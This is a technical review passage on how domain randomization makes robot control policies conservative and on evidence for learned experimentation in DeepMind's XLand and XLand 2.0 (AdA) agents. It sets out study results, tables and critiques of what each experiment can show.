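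Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) made the strongest early case against broad randomization in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, using a larger four-legged robot, the Laikago. Their policies, also memoryless, walked on the real robot after training without randomized physics. Adding the randomization lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot.

The randomization mostly covered variation that the robot didn't face. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass was typically within 5% of the true value, but training varied the mass by 20%. Training also varied the delay from 0 to 20 ms, although the real delay was under 4 ms and the unrandomized policy could already tolerate 17 ms. Randomizing the delay is a plausible reason for the slow movement. A controller that receives old readings corrects errors that have already changed, so strong corrections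 can make the robot oscillate. A policy that can't infer how old its readings are performs best by correcting gently, which limits its speed.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether randomization could compensate for poor controller design. They used a pacing controller with no estimate of the body's velocity and a trotting controller with very stiff motor settings. They trained three policies for each version and recorded the largest disturbance the simulated robot survived for 10 seconds.

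| Largest disturbance survived | Pacing, not randomized | Pacing, randomized | Stiff trotting, not randomized | Stiff trotting, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 18 kg | 9 kg | 18 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 12 ms | 38 ms | 17 ms | 41 ms |
| Sideways push | 22 N | 13 N | 18 N | 12 N |
| Upward slope | 4° | 4° | 10° | 12° |
| Downward slope | 7° | 9° | 5° | 1° |

Randomization greatly increased tolerance of delay but roughly halved tolerance of added mass, even though mass was one of the randomized settings. The stiff trotting policies trained without randomization varied widely in how much added mass they tolerated (18 ± 12 kg), so the drop for stiff trotting is uncertain. None of the four versions worked on the real robot.

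These failures help explain why Xie and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of an earlier study on the same model of robot. *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (Peng, Coumans and colleagues, 2020) found that unrandomized policies failed on the real machine for most skills. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to that study's stiffer motors and lack of velocity readings. They concluded that randomization was neither necessary nor sufficient in their setting, and advised engineers to randomize only the errors they find will break a policy. A policy trained with only random delays tolerated a delay of 32 ms, nearly twice the original limit. They also said that other robots, and faster movements such as running and jumping, may need more randomization.

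### Racing cars, drones and a humanoid

Studies of racing vehicles find a similar trade-off. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) measured lap time and time off the track weighted by distance, so half a metre off for two seconds counts as 1 metre-second. As the friction range widened, lap times tended to rise and the off-track measure fell, so the car traded speed for safety. Randomizing every parameter of the car's handling model made it slower and raised the off-track measure, compared with randomizing friction alone. The paper attributes the slower laps to a cautious strategy that has to work for every possible car, but that doesn't explain why safety also suffered.

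*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a single network that raced two sizes of quadcopter at up to 10 m/s. It flew slightly worse on each drone than a network trained for that drone, but it transferred much better between them. Increasing the randomization helped up to a point, then reduced flight speed.

Some randomization can improve performance even in normal conditions. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* on TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. They trained policies on three sets of randomization ranges and measured how closely each policy followed a command to walk at 0.8 m/s.

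| Setting | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each body part, relative to default | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Motor constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.3452 m/s | 0.2013 m/s | 0.2651 m/s |

Compared with the reference ranges, the error was about 32% higher with the wide ranges and 71% higher with the narrow ones. Sideways walking and turning were about equally accurate in all three cases.

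Cha and colleagues attribute the wide-range result to conservative behaviour but don't explain the narrow one. The narrow result probably arose because they trained the policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested them in another, MuJoCo. The two calculate contact and motion differently, so even the "normal" test differed from training. A narrow range may not cover the difference between the simulators, while a very wide one adds conditions that resemble neither simulator. Error therefore falls as the range grows to cover the difference, then rises as the policy compromises more to handle the added conditions. In the training simulator at its default settings, the narrow policy would probably have done best, as Tan's unrandomized controller did.

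The width of the ranges may not be the only cause, however. The damping and delay ranges all start at zero, so widening them also raises their midpoints, from 0.75 to 2.0 for damping and from 2.5 to 7.5 ms for delay. The wide-range policy therefore trained on robots that were more sluggish on average, as well as more varied.

The size of the error also depends heavily on the test. In another test under normal conditions, with the same 0.8 m/s command, policies trained on the reference ranges averaged 0.42 m/s. If the command was constant, their error was at least 0.38 m/s, almost twice the reported 0.2013.

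Cha and colleagues tested out-of-range performance only for the policy trained on the reference ranges. The share of simulated robots that completed a 20-second walk fell from 94.1% to 89.5% when all the ranges grew by 10%. The study did not run this test on the narrow and wide policies, so it shows the drawbacks of wider training ranges but not how much protection they add.

### Three explanations for the same caution

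A policy may be cautious because it lacks information, because it has too little memory to use the information it gets, or because training failed to find anything better. Their effects add up. Let $J$ be average reward over the training distribution, $\pi$ the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{hist}}$ the best possible policy that remembers the whole episode, and $\pi_{\text{net}}$ the best policy that the network could represent with its limited memory. The trained policy's average shortfall, compared with a robot that always knows the physics, is then

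$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[V^*_\mu]-J(\pi_{\text{hist}})}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{hist}})-J(\pi_{\text{net}})}_{\text{too little memory}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{net}})-J(\pi)}_{\text{failed training}}$$

In the grip example with equal odds, a robot that knows the surface averages 7, one that tests first averages 6, and one that always grips slowly averages 4. A memoryless robot that always grips slowly therefore loses 3, of which 1 is due to missing information and 2 to its lack of memory. A robot with memory that never discovered the test during training also grips slowly and loses 3, but 2 of that is due to failed training. Always gripping slowly is the best compromise available to the memoryless robot, but the robot with memory could do better by testing first.

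Changing the training can separate the explanations:

| Change | If information is missing | If memory is too small | If training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the policy the true physics | caution falls | caution falls | caution may remain |
| Add memory but keep the ranges | little change | caution falls | little change |
| Train longer or widen the ranges gradually | little change | little change | caution falls |
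| Narrow the ranges | caution falls | caution falls | caution falls |

Most of the experiments described so far changed only the ranges, as in the last row, so they can't distinguish the three causes. A narrower range leaves the agent less to be uncertain about, but it also makes training easier.

The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) favours the missing-information explanation, describing the learned behaviour as an average solution that doesn't suit any particular robot or environment. The results on delay fit this account. Lack of memory could have contributed as well for Tan's and Xie's policies, but it is a less likely cause for the humanoid, whose policy had a recurrent network that was also trained to reconstruct quantities the robot couldn't observe.

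There is also evidence of failed training. OpenAI's block-turning policies learned more slowly when they started with wide fixed ranges than when the ranges grew gradually. When Cha and colleagues disturbed the joints at random, they had to leave half of the simulated robots undisturbed for the policy to learn a proper gait. Lee's lecture notes list both problems, that broad ranges can favour actions that are safe everywhere and that they can make training needlessly hard. The car that became slower and less safe when all its parameters varied may be an example of failed training, but there may be no good compromise for such different cars.

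Another check is to compare policies on the wide training distribution. If a narrowly trained policy with the same network and inputs scores higher there than the widely trained one, the wide training failed to find a better policy that was available. If the widely trained policy scores higher there and lower only in normal conditions, its caution may be a reasonable tradeoff when the objective is average performance. A designer who wanted more caution could use a worst-case or tail-risk objective.

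### Does caution fall when uncertainty falls?

The usual remedy is to calibrate the simulator more closely and then randomize less. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), another review, says this makes policies less conservative, and Lee advises randomizing only what remains uncertain after calibration. Some randomization may still help, since the racing-car researchers found a moderate amount useful even with precise system identification.

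Engineers can also fit the ranges to recorded data. Fickinger and colleagues report that policies trained with two such methods, DROID and DROPO, transferred better than those trained with hand-set ranges. But better transfer doesn't necessarily mean less caution, because a policy could transfer well by moving slowly.

A better test of hedging is to give the policy more information while keeping the randomization ranges the same. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues trained a walking robot on the ranges used in rapid motor adaptation, but without that method's module for estimating the conditions. The robot behaved conservatively, which they attributed to the missing module.

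*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) makes the comparison more directly, with a simulated humanoid carrying 15 kg. The policy trained on wide ranges without adaptation walked in a deep crouch, almost on its knees, to keep its centre of mass low. A policy that used rapid motor adaptation to estimate its conditions was less cautious and kept its balance, but its posture was still conservative. It also used more power and tracked commands less accurately than a policy trained with the study's own method, which adjusts the policy to the particular robot inside a model of that robot learned from data. The remaining caution might come from imprecise estimates, or from the difficulty of training on such wide ranges.

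Peng, Coumans and colleagues found a related benefit of adaptation on a real robot. For energetic movements such as a dog's pace or spin, a policy with a single fixed response to all conditions tended to fall, while policies that adapted to the robot performed the movements more consistently. The lack of adaptation led to falls rather than slower movement. A spin depends on momentum, so a slower, safer version may not exist.

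The racing drones are a counterexample. Their designers added online adaptation but didn't get the improvement they hoped for. They suggested that training time, training settings or their choice of parameters might be responsible, which would all be failures of training or design. But there may also have been little useful information for the drones to infer.

Kumar and colleagues compared policies that knew the conditions, estimated them or had no information about them, which is the right set for a test of caution. But their simulations measured how well the robots coped with difficult, changing conditions. To measure hedging, researchers would need to run the same policies on an ordinary floor and compare their speed and energy use.

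The humanoid study suggests that making normal conditions more common in training can also reduce caution. Cha and colleagues' own method replaces most of the randomized parameters with a random neural network that disturbs the joints, much like the one OpenAI used with the Rubik's cube. Half of the simulated robots train without this disturbance. In normal conditions, the resulting policy's forward-speed error was 0.1337 m/s, compared with 0.2013 m/s for ordinary randomization. A policy trained with simpler random forces, also applied to only half the robots, had an error of 0.1449 m/s.

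The two differed, however, in how well they coped with varied physics. With the neural network's disturbances, 99.7% of simulated robots completed the walk within the usual ranges, and 98.4% did so when the ranges grew by 10%. With the simpler forces, the figures were 82.3% and 77.9%, both lower than for ordinary randomization. Robots that practise half the time in normal conditions have less reason to sacrifice performance there. A recurrent policy might even learn to tell within a few steps whether something is disturbing its joints, and could then walk carefully only when needed.

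## Observed behaviour of DeepMind's XLand agents

The robots described so far mostly did one job under varied physical conditions. DeepMind instead trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where the physics stayed the same while the terrain, goals and other players varied. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* that these agents experimented, switched between options, used simple tools and cooperated in games they had never played.

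### Worlds, goals and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the other players. A program builds each world from flat tiles and ramps on up to six levels and scatters coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over it. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. The program always provides ramps to the upper floors and never creates a place that a player can't leave.

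Each player sees the world through its own low-resolution camera, can pick up objects, and has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for 5 seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for 3 seconds and returns it to where it started.

The game gives every player a goal, which consists of one or more *options*, or alternative ways to succeed. Each option is a list of conditions that must hold at the same time. DeepMind had 212 conditions to draw on, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". The reward at any moment is

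$$r_{\mathbf g}(s)=\max_i\ \min_j\ \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The minimum requires every condition in an option to hold, and the maximum means that one complete option is enough. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the player earns 1 for each step on which its goal is satisfied. It therefore pays to reach the goal quickly and then keep it satisfied.

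The agent receives its own goal as input throughout the episode, but not its co-players' goals or the reward. To find out whether it has succeeded, it has to compare what it sees with what the goal requires.

In XLand, the agent is uncertain about what is out of sight and what the other players will do. Objects always obey the same physics, so it faces no equivalent of the unknown friction in the robot studies.

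### Selecting tasks of useful difficulty

A randomly generated task is often too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. DeepMind's system therefore tried each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a control policy that acted at random. It used the task for training only if the results passed three tests:

1. The agent rarely scores high. For example, the system might reject a task if the agent earns more than 450 points in any of its ten attempts.
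2. The agent usually beats the random policy by some margin, such as 2 points in all ten attempts.
3. The random policy scores badly, for instance below 5 points on average.

As the agent improved, some tasks became too easy to learn from and others became learnable, so the mix of training tasks shifted without anyone directing it. In later generations, the agents trained against stronger opponents, in more competitive games and with fewer options per goal. As with OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, the training distribution depended on what the agent could already do.

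DeepMind trained a population of agents at once, each with its own thresholds for the three tests, and periodically compared pairs of them on validation tasks. When one agent clearly did better, the system copied its network and thresholds over the other's, then made small random changes to the copied thresholds.

Training ran for five generations, each starting with new networks that learned partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent. That agent also joined the pool of co-players, which at first held only one player that never moved and one that moved at random. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, made up of about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. That is about 65 two-minute episodes per task.

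### Why the early agents avoided changing anything

Agents trained on the ordinary reward had a reason to avoid moving objects. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep the black cube away from the yellow sphere, and it hasn't yet learned to judge from the image whether they are far enough apart. If the goal is already satisfied at the start of 70% of episodes, and moving objects around leaves it satisfied half the time, standing still earns 630 points on average and moving objects earns about 450. An agent that could recognize success would stand still when the goal was already satisfied and move objects when it wasn't.

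Standing still earns more on average for an agent that can't tell which case it is in, but it isn't a robust compromise, because it earns nothing in the other 30% of episodes. The image did contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases, and later agents learned to use it, so this caution came from incomplete training rather than from facts the agent couldn't observe.

The filter's third test would reject this example because random movement already does well. But the same problem can arise in a task that passes. An agent that stumbles into a rewarded state without recognizing it might end the reward by moving again. Stooke and colleagues say this is why ordinary reward discourages interaction, though they don't report how often the early agents stood still.

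Their remedy was *self reward-play*. The agent earns a reward for satisfying its goal, then for undoing it, then for satisfying it again, all without a reset. The reward becomes

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t=|r_t-r_{t-1}|$$

An agent whose goal is to hold a purple sphere now earns 1 when it picks the sphere up, 1 when it drops it, and nothing otherwise. Training calculates the value of an action only from what happens up to the next change, so the agent learns to bring about that change as quickly as possible. The tasks stay within its abilities because it only has to reverse what it has just done.

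With self reward-play and the task filter, agents earned some reward in 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps. Performance dropped significantly as DeepMind removed the filter, the rule that ignores everything after a change, and self reward-play. Without any of the three, the agents learned nothing useful.

A drawback of self reward-play is that it teaches an agent to abandon success. DeepMind used it only for the first two generations and trained the last three on the ordinary reward. These agents learned partly by imitating agents that already interacted with the world, so they didn't have to overcome the early inactivity again.

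The XLand agents' readiness to move things around came partly from two generations of explicit rewards for changing the world. The task filter probably helped too, because it tended to select tasks in which the agent's own actions made a difference. The rewards and the filter make it harder to attribute the behaviour to varied tasks.

### Scores on games held out of training

The main test set contained 1,678 combinations of a world and a game. The agent played each one with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. DeepMind excluded these worlds and games from training, along with versions of the games that differed only in the colours of the objects. The games were still new combinations of familiar conditions, and the terrain was built from familiar tiles.

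One measure is *participation*, the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward at all. A single rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The other measures deal with the fact that 300 points might be an excellent result in one game and a poor one in another. DeepMind divided the agent's score in each game by the score of the best mixture of a set of reference agents:

$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{agent's score in the game}}{\text{score of the best mixture of reference agents}}$$

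If the agent earns 300 where the reference is 400, its normalized score is 75%. The researchers then ranked the games by the agent's normalized score, so a 10th percentile of 82% means the agent reached at least 82% of the reference score in nine games out of ten.

| Agent | Reward used in its training | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | self reward-play | 91% | 23% | 79% |
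| After generation 5 | ordinary reward | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the percentages compare the final agent with reference agents from the same project, which it outplayed. They don't measure it against a perfect score or human performance. The agent earned at least some reward in every test task except a group that the researchers examined and concluded humans couldn't solve either. Most of these required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and one was broken by a physics bug.

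In the last three generations, DeepMind also chose which agents to copy by their 10th, 20th and 50th percentile scores across tasks. The reinforcement learning maximized average reward, but this selection favoured agents that seldom did badly, somewhat as a tail-risk objective does. An agent that did very well in a third of the games and very badly in the rest would not have survived selection. Some of the agents' breadth may come from this selection as well as from the variety of the tasks.

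### What the researchers counted

The evidence for the reported behaviours ranges from a single episode to 169,000 games.

| Reported behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Experimentation | one episode described in detail |
| Switching between options | one episode described in detail |
| Building a ramp | one episode described in detail, plus videos of other solutions |
| Recognizing success | internal activity recorded over 30,000 episodes |
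| Coping with a new goal mid-episode | 500 tasks |
| Avoiding conflict and cooperating | 169 pairings, each in 1,000 worlds |

The three single-episode cases come from hand-written test tasks, which the researchers designed to reveal a particular behaviour and kept out of training. The final agent averaged 585 of 900 possible points on the 42 hand-written tasks, so it often succeeded. But we can't tell from a high score whether it experimented on the way.

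### The cube puzzle

The best-known example of experimentation takes place in an open room with three cubes. The agent has to get the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is to line up the cubes with purple in the middle.

The agent first pushed all three cubes together. About 10 seconds in, it looked at the result, which had the black and yellow cubes too close to each other, and started moving the cubes again. It repeated this for several dozen seconds. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement by chance, looked at the cubes again and left them alone. Even then, the researchers inferred from its internal activity and its estimate of future reward that it was "clearly not content". They describe the behaviour as a possible fallback for when the agent can't work out the answer.

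The agent would behave the same way if it followed a much simpler rule of moving the objects named in its goal until the goal appears to be met, then stopping. If each attempt took 4 seconds and had a 1 in 20 chance of being right, an agent that learned nothing from its failures would still solve the puzzle in nearly 80% of two-minute episodes. The real odds per attempt are unknown, but this rule could easily produce a single success after 50 seconds.

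The agent's movements weren't clearly test actions either. The goal was visible, the physics was familiar, and all three cubes were in the room, so the agent had to find an arrangement rather than discover a fact about the episode. Looking back at the cubes did gather information, but about whether to stop. DeepMind's later XLand 2.0 hides some of the rules, which gives agents something to discover.

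A more informative test would compare guessing at random with ruling out wrong answers, as Ghosh and colleagues' clothing task did. In the cube puzzle, researchers could count how often the agent returned to arrangements that had already failed. They could also wipe its memory after each attempt, as OpenAI did with the Rubik's cube policy. If the agent solved the puzzle just as quickly without memory, it would have been searching without learning from its attempts.

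There is better evidence that the agent recognized success. The researchers recorded its internal activity and grouped similar patterns. From the group alone, they could tell with at least 80% accuracy whether the agent was currently earning reward, weighting rewarded and unrewarded moments equally. The agent had no access to the reward, so it must have worked this out from the image and the goal. Using the same method, they found no sign that the agent tracked the conditions of options it wasn't pursuing.

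This ability didn't come from varied tasks alone. Alongside reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained the network to predict whether each condition in its goal was true. An agent that can do this is well prepared to rearrange objects until the conditions hold.

### Changing plans

In another hand-written task, the agent had three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. The sphere was out of sight at first, and the agent started carrying the pyramid towards the floor. About 2.5 seconds in, it saw the sphere and took the pyramid there instead.

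The network's estimates of future reward match the agent's change of course. The network made a separate estimate for each option. Before the sphere came into view, its estimate for the whole goal was closest to its estimate for the orange floor. When the sphere appeared, the estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and the estimate for the whole goal followed it.

DeepMind built the network with a module that evaluates each option and switches to whichever looks best. Training also penalized the network when its estimate for the whole goal fell below its estimate for any one option. In goals with several options, the final agent's estimate for the whole goal was at least as high as its estimate for each option about 90% of the time. The episode shows the module working as designed, but it is weak evidence that task variety alone teaches agents to reconsider their plans.

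Switching options is also different from keeping options open. The agent responded to a new opportunity, but it had not held back from either option in case the other turned out better.

In a larger experiment on 500 simple tasks, the agent pursued one goal for 450 steps, then received a different goal and had 900 steps to pursue it. Goals had never changed within an episode during training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory the researchers wiped when the goal changed, so remembering the old goal did not noticeably hurt its performance.

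The result could also mean that the agent was not collecting information useful for many goals, such as a map of where things were. The agent with its memory intact had spent a minute in that world, so such information should have given it an advantage, but it gained almost nothing. Each goal had only one condition, which may have left little room for an advantage, and habits left over from the old goal could have offset some of the benefit. Still, this is the closest the XLand study came to measuring whether knowledge gathered for one goal helped with another.

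### Building a ramp

The tool-use task placed a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a layout that could never occur in training. The agent first moved around the block, then began throwing objects about. After about 5 seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent froze it with its gadget. Its estimate of future reward then jumped, and it climbed the slab to the pyramid.

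Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or because it had learned to disturb its surroundings when it had no better idea. In either case, the slab landed where it did by luck. Freezing the slab is harder to dismiss as luck, because the gadget works for only 5 seconds and the agent used it on the one object that gave it a way up. DeepMind's videos show the agent reaching the pyramid in several other ways, which makes a single fluke less likely, but the number of attempts behind those successes is missing.

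The skill was also limited. When a task needed several ramps to climb several floors, the agent failed.

### Chasms and followers

In one group of hand-written tasks, a chasm lay between the agent and its target. The agent needed to build a bridge, but it walked into the chasm and was stuck there for the rest of the episode. Stooke and colleagues think it acted as though it couldn't get trapped. That was a reasonable assumption in every world it had trained in. It had played hundreds of thousands of different games without learning to avoid irreversible moves, because none of those games had penalized them.

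Another task comes closer to testing information gathering. The agent had to get another player, which was programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor. The agent couldn't see the other player's goal, so it could only discover the solution by moving and watching how the other player responded. Stooke and colleagues report that the agent did not experiment in this way and never earned any reward. After another 100 million steps of training on a version of this task, which took about 30 minutes, it learned to lead the other player to the floor. The agent could therefore perform the behaviour, but varied training had not taught it to find out that the behaviour would work.

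### Cooperation between copies

To study social behaviour, the researchers saved 13 versions of the final-generation agent at different points in its training and made every version play every other. In one game, each player could choose between two equally distant spheres, one of which the other player also wanted. When copies of the same version played each other, versions with more training were more likely to take the sphere the other player didn't want. This did not necessarily give them higher scores. But when an early version, which didn't avoid conflict, played later ones, its score fell as its opponents improved.

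A second game was modelled on the game theory problem chicken, in which each player can give way or try to dominate. Agents again collaborated more with copies of themselves as training went on, but they tended to dominate weaker, earlier versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest this is because collaboration works only if both players are competent enough to do their part. They did not report what happened inside the network during these games.

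The counts make this the best-supported social finding, and the agents had never trained against these saved versions. However, all 13 versions came from one generation that trained on varied tasks. Behaviour changed with more training, but the comparison can't show whether agents trained on fewer games would have changed in the same way.

The descriptions of other hand-written tasks have the same limitation. They compare the fourth generation with the fifth.

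| Task | Generation 4 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the opponent's cube to the home base | often got lost on the way back | usually found its way back |
| Hide from an opponent | moved erratically | moved away, often to the far side of a platform |
| Keep an opponent in view | stopped once it saw the opponent | followed closely |
| Keep a sphere from rolling down a slope without holding it | repeatedly lifted and dropped it | often pinned it against a wall with its body |
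| Hold a sphere that the opponent's sphere doesn't beat | picked one at random | took the opponent's sphere |

### Comparisons with less varied training

None of these experiments trained one agent on many games and another on few, for the same number of steps, and compared their behaviour. The closest was the removal of the task filter, which cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65% in a test that resembled the third generation. Removing the population-based copying cut it by about 20%. The agent without the filter still drew its tasks from the same enormous space, so the comparison shows that the difficulty of the tasks mattered but doesn't measure the effect of variety.

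Stooke and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch on individual hand-written tasks. After 100 million steps, these agents earned 9% of the maximum reward on average. The XLand agent earned 39% with no practice on the tasks and 77% after 100 million steps of practice. Varied training gave it a head start, but it had also already trained about 2,000 times as long as the new agents. An agent trained that long on a single task might have done as well or better on that task.

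Some of the reference agents had trained on simpler or narrower sets of games, such as games with a single condition, so the final agent's median of 112% partly reflects a comparison with agents that had less varied training. But those agents came from earlier stages of the project, and DeepMind did not match their training to the final agent's or compare their behaviour on the hand-written tasks.

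### How DeepMind and others described the result

In its announcement, DeepMind presented experimentation as a general behaviour, useful in many tasks. It reported only "glimpses" of tool use, and wrote that the behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occurred consistently. The cube and ramp episodes fit that description, but they can't show consistency without a count of how often the agent tried and failed.

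Outside readers mostly responded to the breadth of the agents' abilities. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the announcement under the heading *A Step Closer to General AI* (2021). A week after the announcement, Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #159* (2021) emphasised experimentation in its subtitle, which referred to "building agents that know how to experiment". Kokotajlo, in *DeepMind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, first called the result "a somewhat big deal". After reading further, he compared the agents to GPT-1, the small first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and expected that a few more papers and much more computing power would produce something far more capable.

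In replies to Kokotajlo's post, two readers differed over how hard it was for the agent to learn the shuffling it did in the cube room. One pointed out that the physics never changed and that, in some tasks, the agent seemed to try vaguely relevant things at random until one worked. This reader argued that recognizing success is much easier than planning for it. The other was impressed by the trial and error, arguing that to make it work an agent has to choose the right objects, use the method only when it has no better idea, and stop at the right moment, and that deep reinforcement learning rarely produces all of these abilities.

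The most detailed outside account came from the LessWrong writer 1a3orn. In a passage excerpted in the blog post *What I Read* (2021), 1a3orn called the agents' generality "entirely unprecedented" for reinforcement learning. However, 1a3orn thought the network's built-in mechanism for comparing options made the option switching much less impressive, and objected to the extra training on whether each condition held. 1a3orn was more optimistic about tool use, and predicted that agents would learn to build ramps if some training worlds required them.

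In *Proposal*, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner described the agents as behaving "somewhat competently" and called for measurements. They proposed experiments on how an agent's ability to generalize changes with the complexity of its problems.

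## Controlled studies of learned exploration

The 2021 XLand agents met the same physics in every game, so they could learn little about how the world worked by experimenting. Two years later, DeepMind built a version of XLand whose rules change from task to task and trained an agent to discover them. It also retrained the agent many times, changing one part of the method each time, which gives better evidence about causes than the 2021 study does. Other researchers have since tried similar training on language models, which explore by asking questions or calling software tools.

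### Rules that the agent has to discover

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a new environment, XLand 2.0, and an agent called the Adaptive Agent (AdA). XLand 2.0 keeps the generated terrain and coloured objects and adds *production rules*. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of products. When the condition holds, the objects in it vanish and the products appear. Goals and rules can combine into at least $10^{40}$ tasks.

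The program that generates the tasks can hide the rules in three ways:

1. It hides a whole rule, so the agent knows only that a rule exists.
2. It hides one object wherever that object appears in the rules. The agent might know that something near the black cube produces a purple sphere, but not what.
3. It hides the relation. The agent knows which two objects matter, but not whether they have to touch, be close together or be in each other's line of sight.

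A hidden rule is a hidden parameter, like friction in the robot studies. To build a one-player task, the program picks a goal and a chain of one to four rules that leads to it. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce useless ones. Triggering a dead-end rule can make the task unsolvable, so an agent that pushes everything together to see what happens will often fail.

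In this study, an episode is a series of one to six *trials* of the same task. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the objects return to their starting places. The agent keeps its memory across trials until the episode ends. It also sees how many trials remain and, unlike the 2021 agents, its reward.

Repeated trials make information valuable. In one hand-written test task, holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, but the agent has time to reach only one sphere per trial. Over six trials, an agent without memory would average two successes. An agent that rules out its failures succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first trial, 2/3 in the second, and 1 in every later trial, so it averages five. DeepMind trained AdA without the self reward-play it had used in 2021.

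The team tried two ways of selecting tasks that the agent could learn from. *No-op filtering* adapts the 2021 task filter. It compares the agent with a policy that does nothing instead of one that acts at random, and also requires the agent's scores to vary. *Prioritized level replay* keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret, or shortfall from the best possible score. It estimates regret from errors in the agent's reward predictions during the last trial, because even an agent that explores well will predict badly in the first trial.

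The main single-player agent trained with prioritized level replay for 100 billion steps, which took four weeks. For the first 4 billion steps, it also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had trained the same way for a week.

### One task from first try to last

In the hand-written task Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One of two hidden rules creates the cube from a pair of objects, and the other destroys objects that the agent needs. The terrain has drops that the agent can't climb back up, and the agent can see only part of the world at a time.

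With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations of objects and either made the cube or reached a dead end. Once it had found the solution, it collected the right objects by shorter routes in later trials. With eight trials, more than it had in training, its last-trial score was close to that of a copy trained on the test tasks.

AdA's last-trial score rose with the number of trials in more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, and adding a second trial produced the largest gain. Learning to adapt did not make the agent worse on its first trial, where it matched an agent trained only on single trials.

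AdA could be trying combinations of objects out of fixed habit, not because it lacks information. The DeepMind team came close to testing this when it gave AdA demonstrations. During the first trial, a copy of AdA that had trained on the test tasks controlled AdA's body while AdA's memory recorded what happened. In one task, two objects of the same colour make the goal object, and AdA normally tried various objects before finding the rule. After the demonstration, it triggered the right rule immediately and got a perfect score, although it had never trained with demonstrations. When a solution needed three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and kept exploring.

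AdA's exploration therefore depends on what it has already seen. It is less clear whether AdA will give up reward now to learn something useful later. In the grip example, a test is worth more when the robot has more grips left. AdA can see how many trials remain, so if it followed the same logic, it might explore more, and score lower, in the first of eight trials than in a single trial. The team found that its first-trial scores were almost identical in the two cases.

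This could be because the best first move is usually the same. In the task with three spheres, trying a sphere is both an attempt and a test, so there is no reward to sacrifice. Alternatively, training may have discouraged such sacrifices, because AdA learned from the rewards in every trial and later rewards counted for less. The team mentions both possibilities. A task that offered a choice between a guaranteed small reward and a chance to find a larger one would help distinguish them.

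### AdA and human players

The researchers also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks. Because people can't forget a task and start again, each player attempted each task only once, with one to eight trials. After 3.4% of the episodes were lost to technical problems, about 19 attempts remained for each combination of task and number of trials.

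Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as quickly on most tasks. The comparison is limited because the players saw a sharper picture (800 × 600 pixels, against 96 × 72) but reported lag that may have lowered their scores. They had also practised on 23 tasks, whereas AdA had trained for 100 billion steps in similar worlds.

People and AdA also failed at different tasks. In Spacer Tool, the player has to use a third object to push two others close together, because the player destroys either one by touching it. People solved this task but AdA did not, probably because its training tasks almost never required pushing objects with another object. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation in which all the rules were visible, but people did not. That task involves combining eight objects on a plateau without knocking any off the edge, and people probably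 found controlling the movements harder than working out the solution.

### What the team changed

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team trained more agents with different settings, usually one agent per setting. In a separate check with five training runs, the standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 is roughly the score of an agent trained on the test tasks. The differences between settings were considerably larger.

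| What changed | Versions | Effect on adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | the larger pool gave higher scores, especially on the tasks where agents did worst and for the larger network |
| Complexity of the worlds | one empty room or 4,000 terrains | in the empty room, networks above 42 million parameters did worse; with varied terrain, they improved up to 75 million |
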